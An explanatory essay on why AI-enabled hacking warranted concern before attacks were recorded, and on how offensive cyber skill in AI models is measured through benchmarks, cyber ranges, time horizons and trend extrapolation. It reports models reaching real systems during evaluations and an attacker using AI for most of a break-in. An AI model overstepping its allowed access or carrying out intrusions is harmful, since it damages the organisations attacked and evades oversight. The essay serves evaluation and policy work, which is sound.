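# Worrying about AI-enabled hacking before attacks are recorded: the argument from capability trends

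## The argument from rising capability to future misuse

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to break into computer systems, or to help a person do so. Most of the AI systems involved today are general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, which can also write and run computer code. Since at least 2018, researchers have warned that criminals and states would use AI in attacks, and the first warnings came before anyone had publicly documented a case. They reasoned that AI systems were getting better at the tasks that make up an attack, so attackers would sooner or later use them, and defenders who waited for proof would act too late. Largely automated intrusions have been on public record since November 2025, so researchers can now check both the early warnings and the early doubts against events.

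### Terms from computer security and AI testing

A vulnerability is a weakness in a program that an attacker can use to get into a system or take control of it. Software makers fix vulnerabilities by issuing updates called patches. A zero-day is a vulnerability that has no patch yet, usually because the maker does not know about it and so has had zero days to fix it. Attackers often do not need zero-days, because many organisations install patches late or leave passwords and keys exposed.

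A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI models, so that they can compare models with each other and across years. An offensive security benchmark consists of hacking tasks. Many of these are capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs), in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of text that proves the break-in worked. Human security specialists also train and compete on CTFs.

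Most such tests look at one skill at a time, but a real attack is a sequence of steps in which an early mistake can make the later ones fail. A more realistic test uses a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must complete an attack of many steps. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses ranges to see whether a model can keep planning and acting from start to finish without help.

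An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machine, outside the developer's control. The download contains the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output. Developers of other models keep the parameters private and can refuse requests or close an attacker's account.

### From the 2018 report to the first company frameworks

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) was an early and detailed statement of the concern. It grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017, and its 26 authors worked at universities, think tanks, campaign groups and companies. Its argument about hacking started from the cost of labour. Researching each victim took hours of skilled work, so an attacker could send a crude message to millions of people or a carefully researched one to a few. If AI did the research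 and the writing, the attacker could send carefully researched messages to many people. Brundage and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the search for vulnerabilities. They expected more people to become able to attack, each attacker to attack more often, and some targets that had not been worth the effort to become worthwhile.

Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. They pointed out that such an attack might be hard to tell from human work or simple automation, so the lack of documented cases was weak evidence that none had happened. Security researchers had built demonstrations, including a system that wrote tailored messages to Twitter users and got many of them to click a link. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest between programs that attacked one another while defending themselves, but the winning program then did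 badly against human experts. Brundage and colleagues expected attacks soon and urged defenders to prepare.

By 2023, the companies that build the models had taken up this concern. That year, Anthropic and OpenAI published the first frontier AI safety frameworks, in which a developer commits to particular safeguards once its models reach particular levels of capability. Under such a framework, a test result can trigger action before any attack happens. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned review of the evidence.

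### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. The hacking skill that tests measure in AI models is rising.
2. The rise will continue.
3. Some people will use the skill for attacks.
4. Defences take time to build.
5. So there is good reason for concern before any attack is on record.

Defenders who expect attacks have reason to begin early because defences take time to build. Suppose a certain kind of attack starts in month 20, the first public account appears in month 24, and the defence takes 18 months to put in place. Defenders who start when they read the account are ready in month 42, after 22 months of exposure. To be ready in month 20, they would have had to start in month 2, when test scores were their only evidence.

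Test scores leave little doubt that models' hacking skill is rising. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a test range called Zero Energy, a company network whose design had passed a security review and which had no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. AISI had switched off the safeguards, so the result measures what the model can do, which is more than a member of the public would get out of it.

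*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compares an earlier version with its predecessor, partly on real software and hardware. Success on tasks labelled easy rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra, and on tasks labelled hard from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any task in the top class, "Elite". GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, which suggests that the labels are only a loose guide to how difficult tasks are for models.

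However, the skill that tests measure differs from the skill an attacker could use, and the argument does not account for this difference between its first and third steps. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a CTF contest for high-school students in 2025 but solved nothing in a professional one. They also report that results from tests in which a model can read a program's source code do not reliably carry over to targets whose code is hidden. Zero Energy partly addresses this worry because nobody had arranged a route for the model to find, but it is still a simulation.

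Predicting that hacking capability will keep rising means extrapolating from past trends. AISI tracks the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shortened the estimate to 4.7 months as of February 2026. Two newer models then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. These forecasts all underestimated the pace, which counts against the view that the forecasters were exaggerating, but it does not show how long the growth can last. Brundage and colleagues had also cautioned that AI researchers often study a task because it is tractable, so fast progress on popular tasks may be a poor guide to progress on others.

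The claim that some people will use AI's hacking skill for attacks now needs little defence, because they have both motive and access. AI saves an attacker money and time, and anyone can download an open-weight model. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six to ten months behind the leading models in hacking skill, and its later tests found a narrower gap. A developer's controls on its best model therefore delay public access to a given level of skill by less than a year. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber defence, named "cheap, capable open models" among the reasons why attacks now cost less.

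The claim about defences is harder to assess because it covers two kinds of delay. One is the time needed to invent a defence. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a September 2026 post in which Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued that this delay exists. He argued that an attacker gets a clear signal of success, which suits automation, and loses little when an attempt fails. A defender works on live systems, often cannot tell whether an action helped, and may cause the outage they were trying to prevent. Chismon concluded that defence by autonomous AI was not ready to rely on.

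The other delay is the time organisations take to install defences that already exist. The NCSC said in November that established good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. On that evidence, the attacks of 2026 succeed mainly because organisations are slow to adopt known protections. Adopting them still takes time, so the premise stands, but the remedy is much more ordinary than the phrase "AI defence" suggests. AI also shortens some of the delay by helping software makers find and fix flaws. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a speech that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

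### Three levels of recorded misuse

Recorded misuse means a publicly documented case of someone using AI for an attack. It comes at three levels, so "before any attack is on record" refers to several dates.

In an AI-assisted attack, a person carries out the attack and uses AI for some tasks, such as writing a message in another language or sorting stolen files. In a largely automated intrusion, AI carries out most of the break-in, and people make only a few decisions. Large-scale harm is serious damage to many organisations, or to services the public depends on, from attacks that AI made possible or much cheaper.

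In February 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cases of AI-enabled hacking at any level. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* stated that every type of attacker, state and non-state, skilled and less skilled, was already using AI to some degree. The agency thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. Its report drew partly on classified intelligence and described no individual cases, so a strict reader might treat it as testimony and wait for a documented example.

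In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the work of a break-in. Three months later, Bengio and colleagues wrote that they knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. They were also uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale of attacks, since better detection could explain a rise in the count.

Whether AI-enabled hacking has caused large-scale harm is still in dispute. In September 2026 software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but observers had seen no comparable rise in attacks. In early November officials still reported no matching rise in the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with incidents in several sectors. The announcement is good evidence that such attacks have become more common. It is weak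 evidence of harm on a new scale, because the attackers used no new weaknesses and the agency's account, as Martin relays it, contains no count of victims or estimate of damage. The agency expects some of the worst outcomes to come later. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported its judgement that AI malware (malicious software) was likely to hit UK infrastructure by 2028.

Some events fit none of these levels. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. These were accidents rather than misuse, because nobody was using the models for an attack, but they are some evidence about how well the models' hacking skills work outside a test.

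Whether someone was early or wrong depends largely on the level of misuse they had in mind. Someone who voiced concern in January 2024 was late if they meant AI assisting attackers, but nearly two years early if they meant largely automated intrusion, counting from the first recorded case. A sceptic who said that month that AI was playing no part in attacks was wrong, while one who said that no AI had yet carried out most of a break-in was right, as far as the public record shows. In December 2026, someone who worries about widespread damage is still arguing largely from trends.

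### Concern, forecasts and measures

People on both sides also confuse concern, forecasts and recommendations, which need different kinds of support. Being concerned means judging that a possibility deserves attention and preparation, which can be reasonable even at a fairly low probability if the damage would be great. A forecast states that something will happen, preferably with a date and a probability, and events can show it to be wrong. Recommending a measure means claiming that it would do more good than harm, which depends on its cost and effectiveness as well as on the danger.

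The 2018 report keeps its concerns, scenarios, forecasts and recommendations fairly well separated. Its concern is that AI would remove the labour costs that hold attackers back. In one scenario, ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay, infects hundreds of millions of devices, but the report states that its scenarios are "not intended to be definitive forecasts". Elsewhere it forecasts that attacks using machine learning are likely soon, citing a survey at a security conference in which 62% of respondents expected such attacks within 12 months. Its recommendations, such as close collaboration between policymakers and technical researchers, are in a separate chapter.

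A concern can therefore be reasonable even if a forecast based on it fails. If the 12 months had passed without an attack, the 62% would have been wrong about the date, but there might still have been good reason to prepare. A correct forecast also does not justify every measure its author favours. Someone can accept that AI-assisted attacks are increasing and still oppose broad limits on what models may do in security work, because defenders need many of the same abilities to find and fix flaws.

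Critics have two main objections to the argument. One is that the concern is unfalsifiable, since those who hold it can count any attack as confirmation and say that attacks are merely delayed when none occur. The other is that it is premature, since acting on test scores alone may entrench ineffective rules before anyone knows what the real harm looks like. Bengio and colleagues describe this risk as one half of an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, the other half being that waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

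## How hacking skill in AI models is measured

Test scores are the main evidence for acting before harm occurs, so the argument depends on what they measure. A simple score is the share of a benchmark's tasks that a model solves. That share depends on the mix of tasks, so the same model might solve 60% of a set written for students and 5% of a set written for professionals. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024), a benchmark of 40 professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, gave a more meaningful measure by relating models' results to the time human teams took. The best models of the day could solve tasks that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes.

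Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research non-profit, introduced a metric called the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes with a stated probability. A model with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert an hour. The metric was developed for software engineering, and other researchers soon applied it to hacking.

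The hour in the example is human time and measures the task's difficulty. The model may need much less time or much more. One of the paper's main authors explained in a note published by METR (2026) that a time horizon is not how long a model can work independently, although the name suggests it. The author also warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

### Choosing tasks and timing people

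Testers begin by collecting tasks of very different lengths, because they need some that a model nearly always solves and some that it nearly always fails. In an early attempt, described in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), the software engineer Sean Peters combined five benchmarks into a set of 552 tasks. The shortest required a single computer command or part of one, which an expert can supply in about a second. The longest was a contest problem that took the fastest human team 25 hours.

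It helps if a program can check each task's outcome, as it can with the hidden string in a CTF. This favours small, self-contained exercises. AISI's narrow suite, for example, covers finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, attacking websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). AISI cautions that these tasks cover only some of the abilities a real attack needs. If models are better at such exercises than at the rest of an attacker's work, the horizon will overestimate their general hacking ability.

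Another weakness of public tasks is that solutions to old contest problems are online, so a model may have learned them in training. Peters thought it nearly certain that models had seen many of his tasks. He cited an analysis in which such exposure raised accuracy by up to 14 percentage points on some tasks and made no difference on others. He also found that models searched the web for published solutions until he restricted their network access. Both problems make models look more skilled than they are. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* describes the usual remedy, which is to have experts write new tasks and keep them private. Peters also found that some benchmark tasks were impossible to solve, which made models look less skilled than they are.

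Testers then need to know how long each task takes a person. Having experts attempt every task is expensive, so studies mix measured times with estimates, and the results depend heavily on whose times are used. For his hardest tasks, Peters used the time of the first team to solve each one in the original contest. He estimated most of the other times with help from an AI model, using the contest times as reference points for the other CTF tasks. By this measure, the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of only six minutes.

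*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from the same spring, estimated a horizon of about an hour. It used a March 2025 contest in which four AI agents competed against thousands of human teams, and it measured each task's difficulty by how long the median participant took. The median participant is much slower than the winning team, so the same task counts as longer and a model that solves it gets a longer horizon. In a discussion of his post, Peters agreed that using the fastest times could be a significant reason his horizons were so short. It is probably not the only reason, since the two studies used different tasks and Peters allowed each model only 15 to 25 actions on a CTF task.

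Errors in human task times affect trends less than they affect individual horizons. If every time in a study is too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, but the horizon still doubles in the same number of months. The doubling time is wrong only if the error differs between short and long tasks. Peters had the weakest evidence for long tasks, because he relied more on AI estimates as tasks grew longer and more complex.

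### Fitting the success curve

The testers run each model on the tasks, record its successes and failures, and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to human time. The method comes from item response theory, which exam designers use to place the ability of students and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Human time stands in for difficulty:

P(success) = sigmoid(b × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

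Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When t equals h, x is zero and the probability of success is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length lowers x by b, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight.

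Suppose a model has an h of 60 minutes and a b of 0.6. The sigmoid equals 0.8 when x is ln 4, or about 1.39, so at the 80% horizon log₂ h − log₂ t must be 1.39 / 0.6, or about 2.31. The 80% horizon is therefore 60 / 2^2.31, or about 12 minutes. A model with the same 50% horizon but a steeper slope of 1 would have an 80% horizon of about 23 minutes. The table gives the predicted success of both models.

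| Human time for the task | Success if b = 0.6 | Success if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% | 91% |
| 30 minutes | 65% | 73% |
| 60 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% | 27% |
| 8 hours | 14% | 5% |

Readers can therefore get very different impressions of a model from a single horizon. The model with the slope of 0.6 sometimes completes a full day's work, but it succeeds 95% of the time only on tasks of about two minutes or less.

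The formula measures difficulty only by human time, which is a simplification. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but have little trouble with others that people find hard. Chance also affects the results. In Peters's study, each model attempted each task once, and the small model o4-mini came out slightly ahead of larger ones, which he attributed mainly to noise. AISI accounts for chance by recalculating each horizon 1,000 times on random resamples of its tasks and runs, then showing the spread of the results. Errors of this kind can make a model look better or worse than it is, so small differences between models deserve little weight.

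### The AISI and Lyptus studies

AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. The tasks range from ones suited to a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst who knows little about security, to ones that require deep specialist knowledge. In one comparison, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks. A model may use at most 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt. AISI focuses on the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

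Only six tasks in the suite take a person eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few measured human times for any of the six. A larger set of long tasks might prove easier or harder for models, so estimates of the longest horizons could be too low or too high.

The other main study, published by Lyptus Research in 2026, extended Peters's earlier work. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, had listed single attempts among the limitations of that work and announced an extension with a colleague, Jack Payne. Lyptus is a non-profit that grew out of Peters's move into AI safety research. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, the new study added two benchmarks to the original five and produced a dataset of 291 tasks, with time estimates calibrated by ten offensive security professionals. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex (3.1 hours) and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (3.2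 hours) had the longest 50% horizons.

Using professionals addresses the main weakness of the earlier work but may introduce a smaller one. Lyptus Research's recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered participants tasks matched to their skills. Specialists working in their own field are likely to be faster than a typical security professional, so the tasks would be rated as shorter and the models' time horizons would come out somewhat too short.

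AISI's 16-minute horizon and Lyptus's three-hour horizon describe different models at different success rates, so they aren't directly comparable. With the slope of 0.6 from the worked case, a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours would mean an 80% horizon of under 40 minutes. Anyone comparing two published horizons needs to check the success rate first, and then the token budget.

### Token budgets

A token budget is the limit on how much text a model may read and write while attempting a task. It keeps tests affordable and lets testers compare models on equal terms, but it also cuts off attempts that would have succeeded later. Lyptus found that raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens lengthened its 50% horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the pace of progress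 estimated in the same study, it would take about ten months of new models to produce an equal gain.

The size of that jump is less certain than its direction. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, an unsigned summary of the study, states that Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed. The model therefore got a second attempt at those tasks as well as a larger budget, and some of the gain may come from the second attempt. The summary also gives 6.8 hours as the human time for the longest task. If that is right, a horizon of 10.5 hours is longer than any task the model attempted and depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

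Stronger evidence comes from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. AISI and Irregular each gave models far larger token budgets than usual, up to 50 million in AISI's case. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI illustrates the trend with a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about five percentage points per doubling.

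Testing with a low token budget therefore understates what models can do. It also makes progress look slower than it is, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Many older models soon stopped improving with more tokens because they lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. The average run at 50 million tokens cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so the price would deter few attackers.

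Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each run costs $10 and one in five succeeds, a success costs $50. The figure is high when the token budget is too small for most runs to finish. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the additional tokens go mostly to runs in which the model has already made a mistake it can't recover from. AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains from larger budgets may not extend to all software engineering tasks.

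AISI nevertheless keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens when it calculates time horizons. It also uses a simple scaffold (the program that lets a model run commands and see the results), although a better one would raise scores. Both choices keep the results comparable from year to year. The cap is also necessary because the best models succeed so often without it that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

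### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when models solve nearly all of it, so scores no longer show which of two good models is better. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even under the cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap.

Testers need failures to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80% or 50%. Without them, very different horizons fit the same results. With a slope of 0.6 again, a model with a 90% chance of solving a typical eight-hour task has a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and would solve six such tasks in a row 53% of the time. A model with a 99% chance has a 50% horizon of about 1,600 hours and would solve all six 94% of the time. Six successes out of six would be unsurprising whether the horizon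 was two and a half working weeks or 40. Repeated attempts at the same six tasks help only a little, because they give no information about other long tasks. Mythos Preview's horizon therefore has no firm upper bound.

Once a benchmark is saturated, the strongest models look weaker and more alike than they are. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater of the security company Armadin says his company had judged public benchmarks "totally saturated" by the last quarter of 2025. Armadin sells AI-based security testing, so he has an interest in the subject, but other results support his view. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. In a separate evaluation, the same model found two zero-days (previously unknown vulnerabilities) on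 its own, an ability ExploitBench does not measure.

Longer tasks would restore some of the missing range, but a longer task is not necessarily a harder one. In AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level CTF tasks, even with a budget of 50 million tokens. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025. The comparison is rough because AISI later tested a stronger version, but it suggests that the tasks that take people longest are not always the hardest for models.

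### Cyber ranges

Testers can also use a whole simulated network instead of separate tasks. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours, and it allows a model up to 100 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. Counting steps lets AISI compare models even when none finishes.

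Small error rates add up over a long chain. If a model had a 98% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps and could not retry, it would finish the range 52% of the time. At 95% per step, it would finish 19% of the time. Models can retry in practice, so these figures exaggerate the effect, but they help explain why a model can do well on CTF tasks and badly on a range. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle individual tasks well but fail when they must put them in sequence or correct their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate operational risk. But the failures it describes suggest the opposite, because a model that cannot combine its skills is less dangerous than its scores on separate tasks imply.

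*RangeFactory* (2026) found a similar weakness on a larger scale. Its system of AI agents built 1,148 ranges from publicly known vulnerabilities, and the models it tested had trouble extending an attack after gaining a first foothold. They did better when given more information about the task, so a range score also depends on how much the testers tell the model. These ranges were simpler than most real networks because each attack followed a single sequence of steps.

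Failure on a range can be hard to interpret. Mythos Preview initially failed to complete Cooling Tower, an AISI range about operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment). It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result showed little about its ability to attack the equipment. A later version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones, another range, in 6 of 10.

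Success on these two ranges overstates what a model could do to a well-defended organisation, because several features make them easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the work of getting in. AISI built each range to contain a vulnerable path for the model to find. The ranges have no security staff or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would trigger an alert.

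*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how defenders affect an AI attacker's success. With nobody defending, the attacker took over both of the study's networks. In one of them, it gained full control of 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered in a little over four hours. When AI models defended the network, they could deny the attacker every flag. The effect may be larger or smaller in a real company with human staff, because the defenders were AI models and both networks had weaknesses such as reused passwords and traces of an earlier break-in. But defenders would be expected to make attacks harder, so results from undefended ranges are closer to an upper limit than to a typical outcome.

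Zero Energy, the range that GPT-6.2 Astra solved in every run, removes some of the attacker's advantages. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps built it, which took five months according to Constantin, and it follows many recommended defensive practices. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) contrasts the range's stronger security controls with the weak defences of The Last Ones. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the result is still biased upward because no security team was watching and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

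The missing security team matters because skill at avoiding detection does not necessarily rise with skill at breaking in. GPT-6 Astra scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on evasion in Irregular's tests (52% against 51%), despite its gains elsewhere. A range without alarms cannot measure evasion. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time incident response to later ranges, which would let it test whether a model can finish an attack while defenders try to stop it.

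## Extending the trend, and how earlier extrapolations turned out

Tests score models that already exist. To estimate what later models will be able to do, researchers usually assume that the time horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate:

h(t) = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Here h₀ is the starting horizon, t is the number of months since then, and D is the doubling time in months. If the starting horizon is one hour and the doubling time is six months, the formula gives a horizon of two hours after six months, four hours after a year and 16 hours after two years.

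If the true starting horizon h₀ is twice the measured one, every later figure is too low by a factor of two. An error in the doubling time D compounds, so its effect grows the further ahead the forecast goes. The table shows how many times longer the horizon becomes at four published doubling times.

| Doubling time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 months | 5.9 | 34 | 202 |
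| 5.7 months | 4.3 | 19 | 80 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 8 | 23 |
| 9.8 months | 2.3 | 5.5 | 13 |

The horizons projected from the fastest and slowest of these rates differ by a factor of 2.5 after one year and 16 after three. The time needed to reach a horizon H is D × log₂(H/h₀), so it is proportional to the doubling time D. Going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour working week takes 7.2 doublings, which is 34 months at the fastest rate in the table and 71 months at the slowest.

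### Published estimates of the doubling time

In mid-2025, Peters estimated that the best models had a six-minute horizon and that the horizon was doubling about every five months. He fitted the trend to seven models, from GPT-2 (2019) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025). None came out between March 2022 and June 2024, partly because companies had withdrawn many older models. He gave the two oldest models a score of zero on every CTF task without running them, which he considered fair. The early part of his trend therefore depends mostly on one-line computer commands.

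Peters wrote that the horizon could reach a full week in a little over five years. With a doubling time of exactly five months, the formula gives about four and a half years for a 168-hour week and three and a half for a working week. He also said his result almost matched the seven-month doubling time that METR had found for software engineering. The two rates give similar forecasts in the short run, but after three years the forecasts differ by a factor of four.

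In November 2025, AISI estimated that both the 50% and the 80% horizon were doubling every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated 4.7 months for the 80% horizon. The new figure covers the period since late 2024, when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When AISI left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even within that range, a year's growth varies from 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold. Leaving out models also cannot reveal an error that affects all of them, such as wrong figures for how long the longest tasks take humans.

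AISI compared its figure with METR's results for software engineering, which imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period. The tasks are different, so the fast trend is unlikely to be a quirk of AISI's hacking exercises. But the two results are not fully independent, because the organisations tested similar sets of models.

Lyptus's 2026 study produced two doubling times from the same results. The Decoder reports them as 9.8 months for models released since 2019 and 5.7 months for those released since 2024. In two years, a 3.2-hour horizon would grow to about 17 hours at the slower rate and 59 hours at the faster one. A forecaster choosing between these rates has to judge whether the recent pace will last, which can't be determined from the fitted lines.

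The 9.8 months is also hard to reconcile with Peters's five months, since both trends begin with GPT-2. Peters's line, extended back from six minutes in June 2025, reaches about 0.03 seconds in November 2019, the date he used for GPT-2. Lyptus put GPT-2's horizon at 30 seconds, a thousand times longer. The shortest task in Peters's set takes half a second, so his line at that date falls below the range he measured. Long-run doubling times therefore depend heavily on how a study treats old models that could do almost nothing, and which are of little interest to anyone worried about attacks.

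### Peters's line and the Lyptus results

The models with the longest horizons in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, came out about eight months after the newest model in Peters's data. Extended to that date, his trend line gives a 50% horizon of about 18 minutes. Lyptus measured 3.1 and 3.2 hours, roughly ten times as long. His line does not reach 3.2 hours until mid-2027, five doublings after the newest model in his data.

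Much of this gap comes from changes in method. If it were all real progress, the horizon would have doubled five times in eight months, or about once every seven weeks, and neither study found a trend anywhere near that fast. Extending Lyptus's 5.7-month trend backwards from its best models gives a horizon of about 73 minutes for June 2025, which is 12 times Peters's figure and close to the one-hour estimate from the crowdsourced contest study that spring. By this estimate, the horizon really grew by a factor of 2.6 over the eight months, slightly less than the factor of three implied by Peters's trend.

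That calculation probably underestimates how much GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6 improved on the models of mid-2025. Clark reports that both models are above Lyptus's two fitted trend lines.

The two studies used different methods. Lyptus calibrated its task times with professionals, who are probably slower than the winning contest teams in Peters's study, and longer human times lengthen every horizon. Lyptus also limited each attempt by tokens instead of by the number of actions. When Peters announced the follow-up, he also planned more work on prompts to give models a fair chance of success, and better prompts raise scores.

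Scores on tests that stayed the same are better evidence of real progress. Peters noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% of the company's internal CTF tasks in November 2025, up from 27% for GPT-5 in August. On CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in web applications, the score rose from 40% to 80%. These percentages cannot be converted directly into horizons, but gains this large in three months are hard to reconcile with a slow trend.

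Peters's doubling time therefore held up much better than his horizon. His estimate of five months is close to the 5.7 months that Lyptus found for models since 2024, but his starting point of six minutes was probably too low by a factor of around ten. As a result, his trend line gave roughly the right growth rate for hacking skill, but its predicted date for models doing three hours of expert work was more than a year too late.

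### AISI's trend and the models of spring 2026

AISI's trend is a cleaner test because AISI kept its method the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. For six months later, the formula gives 27 minutes if the horizon doubles every eight months and 39 minutes if it doubles every 4.7 months.

The next model, Claude Mythos Preview, had an 80% horizon too long for AISI's tasks to measure. If that horizon was eight hours, it was 12 times the higher of the two extrapolated figures. At 4.7 months per doubling, the trend would have taken another 17 months to reach that length.

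The comparison is rough because it uses a single model, Sonnet 4.5, rather than the curve AISI fitted to the best models at each date. Sonnet 4.5 may have been below that curve, but this would explain the whole gap only if the curve was at more than three hours in September 2025, when Sonnet 4.5 managed 16 minutes. AISI compared the new results with the curve itself and found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded it, at either doubling time.

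Some of the progress happened during a single model's development, since the later version of Mythos Preview did better on AISI's ranges than the first. A chart that plots one result per model by release date would not show this gain, so forecasters who wait for product launches may notice a change some months after the developer does.

In May 2026, AISI could not say whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its task suite was too saturated to show which.

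### The hardest range, December 2026

AISI built harder ranges, the hardest of which was Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at it. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which made headlines, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

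AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when he announced the result that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story published by Geo News, also reports that the speed of progress surprised the institute. De Zoete gave no date or probability, so nobody can score his expectation as a forecast. It is still informative because the people who held it had designed the range and had seen the results of every earlier one.

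The models also succeeded in a way AISI had not seen in its ranges before, by forming and testing hypotheses about the network and building or repairing their own tools. Extending a trend line fitted to familiar kinds of task would not have predicted when this behaviour would appear.

Steady progress can produce a change from no successes to nothing but successes, even though the change looks like a break in the trend. This is because small error rates compound over a long attack. If an attack has 30 steps, a model with a 90% chance of completing each one finishes the attack 4% of the time, and a model with a 99.5% chance finishes it 86% of the time. In a few attempts each, the first model could easily fail every time and the second succeed nearly every time. Zero Energy alone therefore cannot show whether the underlying skill began to improve faster.

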